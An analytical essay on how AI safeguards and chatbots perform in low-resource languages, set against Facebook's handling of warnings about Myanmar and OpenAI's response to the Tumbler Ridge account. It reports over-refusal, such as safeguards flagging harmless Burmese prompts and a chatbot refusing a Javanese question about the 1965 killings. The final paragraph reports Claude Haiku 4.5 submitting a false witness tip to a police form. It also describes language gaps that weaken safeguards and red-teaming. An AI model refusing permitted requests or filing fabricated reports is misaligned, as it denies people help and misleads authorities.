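The benchmark scores a safeguard model by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model flags. A stricter setting raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area summarizes this trade-off across all settings.

Suppose the model ranks six prompts, three of them harmful, from most to least suspicious. If the harmful ones come first, second and fourth, precision at those three points is 1 out of 1, 2 out of 2 and 3 out of 4, which averages 0.92, for a score of about 92. If they come first, third and sixth, the average falls to 0.72. A perfect ranking scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of prompts that are harmful, which is 58 percent in the general subset.

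On general prompts, the safeguards scored an average of 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English. The drops on the two cultural subsets were 6.1 and 5.4 points, and the drops for responses were similar. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI chat model that the team instructed to act as a safeguard, fell only from 94.9 to 92.3. LlamaGuard-4, a dedicated safeguard model that Meta released in 2025, fell from 92.6 to 84.6. The safeguards performed worst in Burmese and Tamil throughout.

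The averages hide how much the three countries differ. These are the scores on general prompts for six of the safeguards that the team tested in each language:

| Safeguard | English | Indonesian | Tagalog | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B (Meta) | 93.9 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| LlamaGuard-4 12B (Meta) | 92.6 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 92.0 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 85.6 |
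| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 85.7 | 80.1 | 58.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 80.0 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 69.3 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 74.9 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| Random guessing | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

These safeguards score 2 to 4 points lower in Indonesian than in English, 4 to 12 points lower in Tagalog and 6 to 30 points lower in Burmese. The Burmese scores also make the safeguards look better than they are, because guessing alone scores 58. LlamaGuard-4 beats guessing by about 34 points in English and about 17 in Burmese, so it loses half of its advantage.

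LlamaGuard-4 is also ten points worse in Burmese than its predecessor, LlamaGuard-3, although the two are almost equal in English. A company that tested a new version mainly in English could easily miss this decline.

Of the tools tested, OpenAI Moderation, which OpenAI offers developers for screening text, came closest to repeating Facebook's problem in Myanmar. At its normal setting, it flagged about 54 percent of the harmful prompts in English, 40 percent in Indonesian and 22 percent in Tagalog, as calculated from its published scores. In Burmese, it flagged none of the 349 harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. A stricter setting would not help, since its Burmese score of 58.3 is no better than guessing. OpenAI may use something better inside ChatGPT, but a developer who relied on this tool for a Burmese chatbot in 2025 effectively had no filter and might not have known it.

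### Local knowledge

Scores fall much further on requests that depend on local norms. GPT-4o scored 65.2 on the content generation prompts in English and 59.7 in the regional languages. Across all the safeguards, scores on these prompts averaged about 36 points lower than on general prompts, both in English and in the regional languages. That is roughly six times the drop from changing the language. Mentions of local places and festivals do not explain the gap. GPT-4o scored 98.9 in English and 98.1 in the regional languages on the in-the-wild prompts, which include such mentions but have an obvious intent. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that safeguards lack the cultural understanding to judge taboos and political sensitivities.

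Much of the 36-point drop comes from how the team scored the prompts, though. More than half of the content generation prompts are labelled "sensitive", and the team scored these as safe. A safeguard therefore loses points for being cautious about requests that the annotators could not agree on. Only 22 percent of the prompts count as harmful, so guessing scores 22 here, compared with 58 on general prompts, and the two subsets are not really comparable. Without the sensitive prompts, the English score of Llama 3.3 rises from 67.9 to 92.5, about the same as on general prompts.

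Some of the labels are also debatable. One request that the annotators considered obviously harmful was for a blog post telling people in Myanmar that criticism of Buddhism is acceptable. Such a post may well offend many people there, but critics of Wirathu, the anti-Muslim monk, would need to be able to write something like it. A model's low score here may only reflect a different standard for free speech. The results for Myanmar are shaky in any case, because only eight of its content generation prompts, each written in English and Burmese, count as harmful.

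A small experiment gives better evidence that local knowledge matters. The team told three models to consider the relevant country's norms. This raised the score of SEA-LION, which was trained extensively on Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points on prompts in the regional languages, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did slightly worse. Telling a model to consider Burmese culture seems to help only if its training data covered that culture well. Facebook's emigrant reviewers had a similar gap in their knowledge of new slurs.

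### How often chatbots refuse or answer safely

A safeguard model is only one layer of protection, and Tasawong and colleagues also gave the prompts to chat models and measured how many of the answers were safe. On general prompts, the share of safe answers fell from 98.9 percent in English to 98.4 percent in the regional languages for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 97.4 to 97.2 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. It fell further, from 90.9 to 83.6 percent, for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that anyone can download. The gap between English and the regional languages was wider on the in-the-wild prompts, at about 5 points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and 12 for Llama.

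Other AI models rated the answers as safe or unsafe, which makes the regional figures too good. LlamaGuard-3, which rated the answers to general prompts, caught about 73 percent of the harmful responses in the benchmark's own English set but only 44 percent in Burmese. Even if it had missed more than half of GPT-4.1's harmful answers in every regional language, roughly 96 percent of the answers would still have been safe. On the cultural prompts, one model rated the English answers and a different one rated the rest, so the 5-point gap there is less certain.

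Results for African languages vary even more between models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, had a refusal rate 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Llama 3.3 70B refused a significant share of the English prompts but none of the Yoruba prompts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages well and resisted harmful requests in each.

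A model that barely understands Yoruba can look safe because its answers are too confused to be useful. The study therefore recommends publishing comprehension rates next to refusal rates. Otherwise a company might improve its model's Yoruba, see harmful output rise, and wrongly conclude that its safety training had got worse, when the model had only become able to do what people asked.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released better ones. The trend for the leading commercial models is encouraging. GPT-4 gave harmful output about a third of the time in low-resource languages in the 2024 study, while GPT-4.1 did so in perhaps 2 to 4 percent of cases in Southeast Asian languages. The comparison is rough because the prompts and languages were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Facebook failure is clearly present in safeguard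 models and freely downloadable chat models, but much less evident in the best commercial chatbots, at least in Indonesian.

People in the Philippines also often mix Tagalog and English in a single sentence, as in the Taglish comments that a marketing firm produced with ChatGPT. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that mixed text weakens safeguards. Nearly all the tests above use one language at a time, so they may overestimate how well safeguards work in the Philippines.

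### Over-blocking

AI safeguards can block harmless requests and allow harmful ones, just as Facebook removed posts about chairs and split peas but left up calls to kill people. Lucas and colleagues describe a student who asks a chatbot in Javanese about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, mainly of suspected communists. The chatbot refuses to answer, although it gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer to the same question. It also writes anti-Chinese conspiracy theories in Javanese that it declines to write in English.

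The paper calls the model GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, and attributes the finding to a study from January 2024, before GPT-5 existed, so this example is at best an anecdote about GPT-4. It still shows why a model's answers about the killings matter, because Indonesian schools and governments long suppressed the subject and a student might have few other places to ask.

In the Southeast Asian benchmark, which has firmer numbers, LlamaGuard-4 wrongly flagged 9 percent of the harmless general prompts in English, 10 percent in Indonesian, 25 percent in Tagalog and 36 percent in Burmese. The share of harmful prompts it caught fell only slightly, from about 70 percent in English to 65 percent in Burmese. Nearly all the harm from its weak Burmese therefore falls on people with legitimate questions. OpenAI Moderation has the opposite problem, since it blocks nobody in Burmese. A company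 therefore cannot assume that its safeguard will block too much rather than too little in a language it handles poorly.

Over-blocking does not always get worse outside English. *TukaBench* (2026) tested models on harmless prompts in English and six African languages and found that they often refused close to half of them, with no clear difference between English and the rest. Many models apparently refuse because of alarming words, with too little weight given to the meaning of the sentence. A larger share of answers in the African languages were irrelevant or incoherent. Such answers are not much more useful to the person asking than a refusal, but refusal counts leave them out.

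Even counting refusals is hard. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models usually begin an English refusal with "I cannot", while in Farsi they tend to explain first and decline later, perhaps because a blunt refusal seems rude. The AI judge used to grade the answers missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start. One of the models was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English and often refused harmless questions. An automated test could have missed many of those refusals, and a company that relied on it would have thought its Farsi users were getting help.

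### Which languages researchers and companies test

Problems like these can go unnoticed for a long time because most safety research is about English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. English-only safety papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers did not mention which language they had studied. Lucas and colleagues later found that only 18 of 207 studies meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

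The companies' own testing was also narrow. Yong and colleagues reviewed developers' published reports on 24 top-ranked models. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses). Meta's report on Llama 3 gave red-teaming results for eight languages, but not for Indonesian. Other developers then adapted Llama 3 to Indonesian. This carries an extra risk, because one study reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues found that training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even if the new text is harmless. These figures describe the first half of 2025, and companies may test more languages now.

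A company that tests many languages can also hide a failure by publishing only the average score. In one test that Yong and colleagues reanalysed, Vicuna, an open model from 2023, had an average harmlessness score of 69 across ten languages. Its score in Bengali was 18, so the average is useless to someone in Bangladesh. Publishing the result for every language, or at least the worst one, would be more informative and would require no further testing.

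### What it would take to fix the gap

After building the Southeast Asian benchmark, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard, which they describe in *SEA-Guard*. They could not find enough local training data, so they had AI models write it. One model drafted guidelines for a given country and topic. Another wrote prompts in the role of, for example, a person of a certain age living in that country. To label each prompt, a model reasoned about it ten separate times, and the team averaged the verdicts. After removing samples that were off-topic or too repetitive, they had 870,000 samples per language.

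The largest version of SEA-Guard scored 79.5 on culturally sensitive prompts and 75.2 on responses. Google's ShieldGemma, the best existing safeguard model on prompts, scored 75.1 and 55.2. The gain on prompts is modest, and the gain on responses looks large mainly because ShieldGemma does poorly on them. Another existing model, Qwen3Guard, came within 0.1 points of the smallest SEA-Guard on responses. The team that built SEA-Guard also designed the test and its definition of harm, which probably helps SEA-Guard somewhat. More impressively, the largest version's scores varied by less than one point between the region's languages, so Burmese no longer lagged behind.

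The training data was weak in Burmese, however. Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 samples each and rated 8 percent as poor. Most of the poor samples were in Burmese. If the team divided its checkers evenly among the languages, around a third of the Burmese samples they checked were poor. The model that wrote the samples sometimes switched from Burmese to Thai or English, and the labels were sometimes wrong, so producing good Burmese training data with AI requires a model that is already good at Burmese.

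Other remedies need less data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a safeguard that outperformed larger ones after training on only 1,000 examples. They also cite a study that found translating a text into English before checking it worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues object that translation removes the context that makes a text harmful. Facebook's "rainbow" translation was an extreme case of this. Translation has improved a great deal since 2018, but it may still fail on new slang and coded insults.

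Training on local examples seems to help wherever anyone tries it. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a small model to recognise refusals in African languages. It scored above 90 on a standard accuracy measure, while an existing multilingual model with no African training data scored below 70. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 English dialects and found an average gap of almost 16 percentage points between standard American English and the rest. Training on dialect examples cut the gap to 0.2 points or less, although the classifiers still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects. The researchers treat those remaining errors as proof that later training cannot fully make up for a poor start. But the size of the reduction is also a good argument that companies could fix most of the problem now.

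It would also be cheap. Facebook had to find, train and pay a separate team for each language, because a Burmese reviewer couldn't review Tagalog posts. One AI model can process every language, and improvements in its general ability often help with many of them at once. Tasawong and colleagues paid their annotators $18 an hour. If five people had spent five minutes each on every sample in the benchmark, the wages would have come to about $162,000, or about $23,000 for each of the seven regional languages. The total is about a quarter of what Facebook's reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned in a year. That money would pay only for a test, but Facebook lacked one in Myanmar and for years did not know how much it was missing there.

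Companies won't necessarily do this work just because it costs little, since Facebook could have afforded Burmese reviewers too. The work also has to continue as slurs change, and Facebook neglected to keep its Burmese classifier up to date. An AI company still needs a few people who read Burmese to review flagged conversations and hear appeals.

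## How warnings reached Facebook and how long it took to act

Facebook's software detected few dangerous posts in Burmese, so the company relied on people in Myanmar to report them. From 2012 onwards, activists, researchers, the government and UN investigators sent warnings, some about a single post and some about hatred spreading across the whole site. Some warnings went to employees who had no power to act, and others to employees who could not read Burmese. Sometimes the sender had reported the wrong part of a post. Even a warning that reached the right person could wait for days, because there was no deadline for answering it.

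### Briefings at headquarters

Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the Myanmar digital rights group MIDO, spoke to Facebook policy directors at conferences in Baku in November 2012 and in Bali in October 2013. She and her colleagues also emailed the company to ask how to get posts reviewed and report an emergency. Nobody replied, according to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), in which Myanmar activists list the warnings they gave.

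In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker on a fellowship at Stanford, told Elliot Schrage, the Facebook vice president who ran communications and public policy, about hate speech and fake pages in Myanmar. Schrage put her in touch with internet.org, Facebook's project to bring the internet to developing countries, and with two officials, one of whom worked with civil society groups. Callan told Reuters that none of them could deal with "the actual problem". In March 2014 she returned to Facebook with Htaike Htaike Aung and met the "compassion team", which then worked mainly on bullying. She later told WIRED she had come away thinking that Facebook saw Myanmar as "a connectivity opportunity rather than a big pressing problem".

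Facebook's compassion team spent several months of 2014 working with activists to translate the company's reporting tool into Burmese. But at the end of that year Facebook still had only one reviewer who could read what people reported, and the activists called the new tool "a road to nowhere". In July 2014 the company also promised to speed up the translation of its rules, but the translation didn't come out until 14 months later.

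Between March and December 2014, the researcher Matt Schissler told Facebook officials in calls and messages about hate speech, false rumours and fake accounts. Facebook removed one page he and other activists pointed out, whose name included a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims". In March 2015 he spoke to more than a dozen employees at the company's headquarters in California. One asked whether a genocide against the Rohingya was possible, and he said yes.

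Two months later David Madden, the founder of a Yangon technology hub called Phandeeyar, gave a talk there too. He warned that Facebook could play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He also showed a doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's best-known politician, in a Muslim headscarf, which somebody had made to turn Buddhists against her. Madden left thinking that Facebook would act. He and his colleagues contacted the company "many dozens" of times over the next few years, and in 2018 he still wasn't sure what it had done in response.

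Facebook could easily remove a page once somebody had pointed it out. But acting on a warning about the whole country would have required hiring people and changing its software, and the employees who met Callan, Schissler and Madden apparently couldn't order that.

The importance of these talks is also easier to see now than it was in 2015. Facebook presumably received alarming warnings from many countries, and most did not end in mass killing, so it can reasonably dispute that it should have foreseen 2017. This is a weaker excuse for not giving the activists what they kept asking for, such as more people to contact and staff who knew the language, because those would have been useful even if no mass killing had followed.

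### The Mandalay riots

In July 2014, riots broke out in Mandalay after a false rumour spread on Facebook that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman. Two men died. Zaw Htay, an official in the president's office, phoned Chris Tun, who ran the consulting firm Deloitte's business in Myanmar, for help reaching Facebook. Tun tried to contact Facebook officials in the United States until late at night, without success, and then fell asleep. The president's office then blocked Facebook in Mandalay. Tun told WIRED that when he woke up, he had five or six emails from Facebook officials worried that people couldn't reach the site.

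Sarah Wynn-Williams, then Facebook's director of global public policy, describes the delay in a memoir summarised in Beesley's *False Facebook reports about alleged rape sparked fatal Myanmar riots* (The Irish Times, 2025). She received an email saying that the government wanted certain posts removed because people were dying. A case officer in Dublin didn't think the posts broke the rules, but the officer could not read them, and Google Translate did not yet cover Burmese. A more senior official tried to reach the company's only Burmese-speaking contractor. Five hours passed before word came that he was at a restaurant and was expected to be at a computer in fifteen minutes. Two hours later it emerged that he did not have his work laptop.

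Wynn-Williams finally found people at headquarters who could take the posts down, but they first had to get the links from the senior official, who was travelling. The government lifted the block four minutes after they removed the posts, at 4.30 in the morning in Myanmar. This account is one former employee's recollection, in a book critical of the company, but Meta did not dispute the details when The Irish Times asked about them. It replied that the facts had been public since at least 2018 and that it had been too slow to act on abuse in Myanmar.

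The lack of Burmese speakers explains why the case officer was unsure, but only part of the delay. Someone with enough authority could have hidden the posts within minutes and had them translated afterwards. A government could abuse such a policy by calling any criticism an emergency. But people were already dying, and hiding the posts until a Burmese speaker checked them the next day would have done limited damage.

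Facebook also seems to have noticed the block much faster than the riots. This may show what it cared about, but a more charitable explanation is that a sudden loss of users shows up in a company's own data, which staff can understand without reading Burmese.

### Reports about the wrong part of a post

Users can have a clear warning rejected because of how the reporting tool works. In 2014 someone posted a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, and called him "a traitor to the nation". Users shared the post 229 times, and one activist reported it as harassment. Facebook replied that it had reviewed the photo for hate speech and found no violation. Activists complained repeatedly for six weeks before an employee explained that they had reported the photo and not the comment above it. The post eventually came down.

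The activists could hardly have known that Facebook's system treated the picture and the accusation as separate items, because they appeared on screen as one post. A photo of an aid worker breaks no rule on its own. Culliford and Heath described a similar defect, which hid the text around some reported photos from reviewers.

The UN investigators studying the violence against the Rohingya may have had a similar experience. A post called a human rights defender a Muslim and a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with them. Users shared or reposted it more than 1,000 times, and several commenters called for his murder. One wrote, "If this animal is still around, find him and kill him."

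The investigators reported the post four times through Facebook's ordinary reporting tool, and each time Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. They then wrote to an official Facebook email address and got no reply. The post came down several weeks later, after they contacted someone they knew at the company, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder*. Months afterwards they found at least 16 reposts. Meanwhile the man received death threats, and neighbours and taxi drivers told him they had seen his photo.

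Facebook never explained the four rejections. The investigators had reported the post, but the open calls to kill him were in the comments, so a reviewer who looked only at the post may have seen just an insult. But a reviewer who knew Myanmar would have understood how dangerous it was to call someone a Muslim traitor there, even without the comments. The case is strong evidence that the ordinary reporting tool did not work, because these users wrote good reports, persisted, and had the UN's backing, yet still needed a personal contact.

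### An emergency channel without deadlines

From 2015, a small group of Myanmar activists could bypass the ordinary reporting tool and contact a Facebook official directly when they found a post that might lead to violence. The official was often Mia Garlick, the policy director for Asia-Pacific, who asked moderators to look at the post quickly.

The speed of this channel varied greatly. Activists sent most of their warnings in the evening, when the staff who managed Myanmar from Australia were asleep. In June 2017 a Facebook manager advised them to use the ordinary reporting tool as well, saying that reviewers handled those reports in six hours on average. The activists later calculated from their own data that the median wait was closer to 48 hours, not counting reports that nobody reviewed. The manager may have been quoting an average for all countries, which would have been of little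 use to people in Myanmar.

In November 2017, two months after the worst of the army's attacks on the Rohingya, Facebook took three days to remove a threat against a prominent journalist that had been reported through the channel. By then other users had copied and shared it many times. The journalist left Myanmar that month, WIRED reported.

Facebook also tended to remove only the copy that the activists had reported, and left identical posts up. Software can find exact copies fairly easily, even without interpreting the language. But someone had to tell Facebook's engineers to set this up, and the activists dealt almost entirely with the company's policy staff. Facebook didn't respond to the activists' offers to help design better systems.

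Zuckerberg later cited one case from this period as a success. In September 2017 messages inciting violence spread across Myanmar through Facebook Messenger. Many people received them from strangers, and Messenger had no button for reporting them, at least in Myanmar. On 9 September Victoire Rio, then at Phandeeyar, warned Facebook by email that the messages could set off violence across the country. WIRED reported that the groups involved linked the messages to at least three violent incidents, including an attempt to burn down an Islamic school.

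In 2018, Zuckerberg told an interviewer that Facebook's systems had detected the messages. Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us." The messages had circulated for three days before the activists found them and wrote to Facebook, and for more than four days before the warning reached Zuckerberg. Most of that time passed before Facebook had received any warning, so the missing report button and weak software probably caused more of the delay than slow escalation did.

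Rio's email may have reached the top of the company within a day or two of arriving. But she barely got a response, and learned only in December, when Facebook staff visited Myanmar, that Zuckerberg had seen it. The groups thought the warning had got through only because one of them spoke confident English and knew senior people at the company.

Zuckerberg apologised to the Myanmar groups by email for not having made their role clear, and promised to make reporting easier in Messenger. A Facebook spokesperson confirmed that the groups had reported the messages first and said, "We should have been faster", according to Ratopati's *Facebook apologises after Myanmar groups blast Zuckerberg*. The New York Times' *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here’s His Apology* reports that the groups wrote back to ask, among other things, how long Facebook took on average to respond to a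 report of hate speech.

### The Trusted Partner channel

By 2018 Facebook also had an official channel for warnings from outside groups. Members of its Trusted Partner programme, which included 465 organisations in 122 countries by early 2023, can report posts and accounts separately from ordinary users. Meta says a team on duty around the clock receives these reports, prioritises anything that might cause imminent harm, and brings in a native speaker if a post is not in English. Such a team could have saved hours during the Mandalay riots.

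*Safety at Stake* (2023) gathered evidence from 24 members of Meta's Trusted Partner programme. It was published by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and is itself a member. Some partners got an answer to their reports the same day, but almost all had at some point waited more than a month, and more than a third had waited several months. In June 2022, Internews reported posts inciting violence against LGBT people. Meta replied 232 days later, in February 2023, that the posts broke no rule.

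One partner reported posts that falsely accused a man of belonging to the Islamic State, and warned Meta that they were dangerous. Meta left them up. The man was later murdered, and Meta removed the posts only after the partner sent it a news article about his death. The posts may have had nothing to do with the murder, but the partner had joined the programme to flag this kind of risk.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Meta usually answered its Ukrainian partners within 24 to 72 hours, which it had not done before. Partners in Ethiopia, who sent similar reports about the war in Tigray, waited weeks or months. Five years after the open letter, the partners outside Ukraine who got the quickest answers were still usually those who could message a Meta employee on WhatsApp or Signal. One partner feared that Meta would lay off its contact and considered writing to Zuckerberg to ask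 him not to.

Meta objected that the sample was too small to give a full or accurate picture. Internews had spoken to about 5 percent of partners, all of which it already knew, and people with complaints may have been keener to take part. But Meta had made a better sample harder to get by withdrawing from a planned joint review of the programme and declining to tell its partners about the study. It blamed earlier delays on the Covid pandemic. It would not disclose its average response time, but said it now generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days.

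Meta published some numbers two years later, after the Oversight Board asked it to examine how quickly it answered partners. The request came out of a case in Haiti. A partner reported a video of a crowd trying to reach a prisoner, with a call for a lynching, 11 days after it was posted. Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Board thought so much time had passed by then that Meta should have left the video up as news.

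The figures in Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) look much better than what partners told Internews. The median response time fell from 1.02 days in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.87 days in the same quarter of 2024. Meta resolved 81 percent of cases within five days, up from 69 percent, although partners reported about four times as many posts and accounts.

Both accounts can be true, because a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases took, and a case without a final answer has no response time to count. One frequent user of the channel told Internews that most reports now got an answer within five days, but that around 20 percent took weeks or got none. That is close to the 19 percent in Meta's figures. If the number of cases grew as fast as the number of items, about two and a half times as many cases took longer than five days in 2024 as in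 2022.

Meta does not publish these figures by country. It groups Myanmar into an Asian region that stretches from Turkey to Japan, so a partner in Yangon still can't find out how long an urgent report is likely to take. The figures also don't show how often Meta removed what partners reported.

### The Human Rights Myanmar audit

Most people in Myanmar have no special channel to Facebook and must use the ordinary reporting tool, which Human Rights Myanmar tested in its 2025–26 audit. The group sent its reports from inside the country, through accounts not visibly linked to it, and always chose the hateful speech category. Facebook therefore had no obvious reason to treat the reports differently from anyone else's.

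The group judged posts by the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework for deciding when speech is harmful enough to restrict. Its criteria are the political context, the speaker's influence and intent, the content, how far it spreads and how likely it is to cause harm. Facebook says its rules draw on the same framework, and in some respects they forbid more. Posts the group judged harmful enough to restrict should therefore usually have broken Facebook's rules too.

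But these were the group's own judgements, and it often couldn't know who was behind an account or how many people had seen a post. About three quarters of the posts contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, 61 percent accused a whole group of being criminals or a threat, and many did both. Only 1 percent openly called for or celebrated violence. Reviewers could reasonably disagree more about some of these posts than about a call to kill someone. The group reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the test, so the results don't show how well Facebook handles the worst material.

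| Stage | Posts | Removed or gone | Rejected | Never decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month, before any report from the group | 232 | 132 | | |
| Reports | 100 | 3 | 89 | 8 |
| Appeals | 89 | 13 | 68 | 8 |

Fifteen percent of the appeals succeeded. At the end, 84 posts were still online. Facebook had rejected the appeals for 68 of them, and had yet to decide the appeals for 8 and the reports for the other 8.

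The appeals also give some idea of how accurate the first decisions were. Facebook eventually removed 16 of the posts that the group reported, but only three on first review. By its own later judgement, it had wrongly rejected the reports of the other 13, and anyone who gave up after the first answer would have seen few posts removed.

The median wait was four days for a report and six and a half for an appeal. In the activists' earlier data, a report took about two days. The samples are too different to prove that Facebook has become slower, but it doesn't seem to have become faster. Most of a post's viewers see it soon after it appears, so even a successful complaint usually comes too late to prevent much harm.

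Facebook decided 32 of the 100 reports within two days. Most of the remaining decisions were rejections at exactly 96 or 120 hours, and most appeals ended in a rejection after exactly 156 hours. The group suspects that a timer may have closed these complaints unread, to stop the backlog from growing. Facebook had a similar plan in 2019 to close some hate speech reports automatically.

Human Rights Myanmar also says the pattern could have an innocent explanation, such as batch processing, queues or internal response targets. Batch processing alone doesn't explain it very well. If staff cleared a batch at a fixed time each day, two complaints would have waited equally long only if the group had sent them at the same time of day.

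The group found no cluster at 156 hours among the 13 successful appeals. If the same kind of review had produced all the decisions, about half of those appeals should have come at 156 hours. The rejections at 156 hours therefore probably came from a separate process. Someone may still have read every complaint. Reviewers might remove a post as soon as they see that it breaks a rule, while software holds back the other answers until a set time.

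Facebook's records of who or what closed each complaint could settle the matter. Neither Human Rights Myanmar's report nor DVB's news article *Meta’s moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026) includes a reply from Meta.

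## How AI companies act on warnings

Facebook depended on outsiders for most of its warnings about Myanmar, and often had nobody on duty who could read the posts. OpenAI had neither problem when a ChatGPT user in Canada began to describe gun violence. Its own software detected the conversations, and its staff read and debated them, but the company did not tell the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

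In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. Some employees thought the chats showed an intention to commit real violence, and several urged senior leaders to alert the Canadian authorities, according to The Peak, a newsletter summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police.

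On 10 February 2026, about eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, five of them children at the local secondary school, and then herself. She wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on 26 February that she had used a second account. OpenAI's software had caught her the first time, but its system for recognising people who return after a ban missed her, and the company found the second account only after her name became public.

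OpenAI was also slow to speak up after the shooting. Its representatives met provincial government officials the next day and did not mention the account. A day later they asked their contact in the government to help them reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to a provincial statement reported by The Post Millennial, a partisan news site. The representatives may not have known yet that the killer was a banned user. But since they asked for an introduction, OpenAI probably had no working contact at the RCMP. If its leaders had sided with the worried employees in June 2025, the company's report might have gone to a general inbox first. Myanmar's government had similar trouble reaching Facebook during the Mandalay riots.

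### The old threshold and the new one

O'Leary says OpenAI made its June decision because reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for going to the police. This threshold works badly for a company that detects people early, because the earlier the software flags someone, the less likely that person is to meet it. Van Rootselaar's attack was eight months away, so it was not imminent in any ordinary sense, and even an accurate reviewer might have made the same decision. Banning the account then made it harder to notice if the danger became imminent later, because OpenAI could no longer follow her conversations unless it recognised her new account.

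OpenAI has since loosened its threshold for referring users. It may now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. This claim is hard to test because the company now knows how the case ended.

She also wrote that the work with outside experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago", so it started before the shooting. OpenAI could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might then have referred Van Rootselaar in time. Reviewers had already read those accounts, so rereading them should have taken less work than searching for new cases. O'Leary promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to periodically reassess how sensitive the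 automated systems are, but she did not promise to recheck old bans when the criteria change.

A referral might not have prevented the killings. The local police already knew Van Rootselaar, because they had been called to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). She had also apparently made a game on Roblox, a platform popular with children, that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. An officer who knew this history and had also seen OpenAI's chats would have had better grounds to act than with either alone, but might still have decided there was too little to go on. The best argument for a low referral threshold where the police are trustworthy is that a company that sees only conversations is badly placed to judge how close someone is to violence.

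In Myanmar, activists mostly reached Facebook employees who could not order the changes they asked for, and the moderators who received individual reports often could not read them. At OpenAI, by contrast, the warning reportedly reached people who had enough authority and could read the chats, but they followed a rule that was too strict. More reviewers or better software would not have changed what happened to the first account. Someone who had studied only Myanmar would have correctly predicted that an AI company would fail to act on a serious warning, but would probably have expected the failure in Burmese, not English.

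### What Canada got from OpenAI

Canada's federal ministers summoned OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said afterwards that the government would make changes itself if they did not come very quickly, The Logic reported. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. At the ministers' request, OpenAI promised direct points of contact with Canadian police so that urgent referrals would reach the right people quickly. The activists in Myanmar had spent years asking Facebook for more people to contact. OpenAI also promised to direct users in distress to helplines in their own country or region.

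Getting information out of OpenAI has been slower. In February the privacy commissioner of British Columbia asked for its policies and for details of how its products had interacted with Van Rootselaar. The company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the documents. OpenAI then challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). It may have sound legal reasons, especially as victims and their families are suing it in at least 37 cases (The New York Times, 2026). But until a court or regulator sees the documents, the public has mostly OpenAI's own account of why it kept quiet.

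In September, British Columbia's attorney general was still asking the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second warning concerned an AI model rather than a user. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted the form with the message "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

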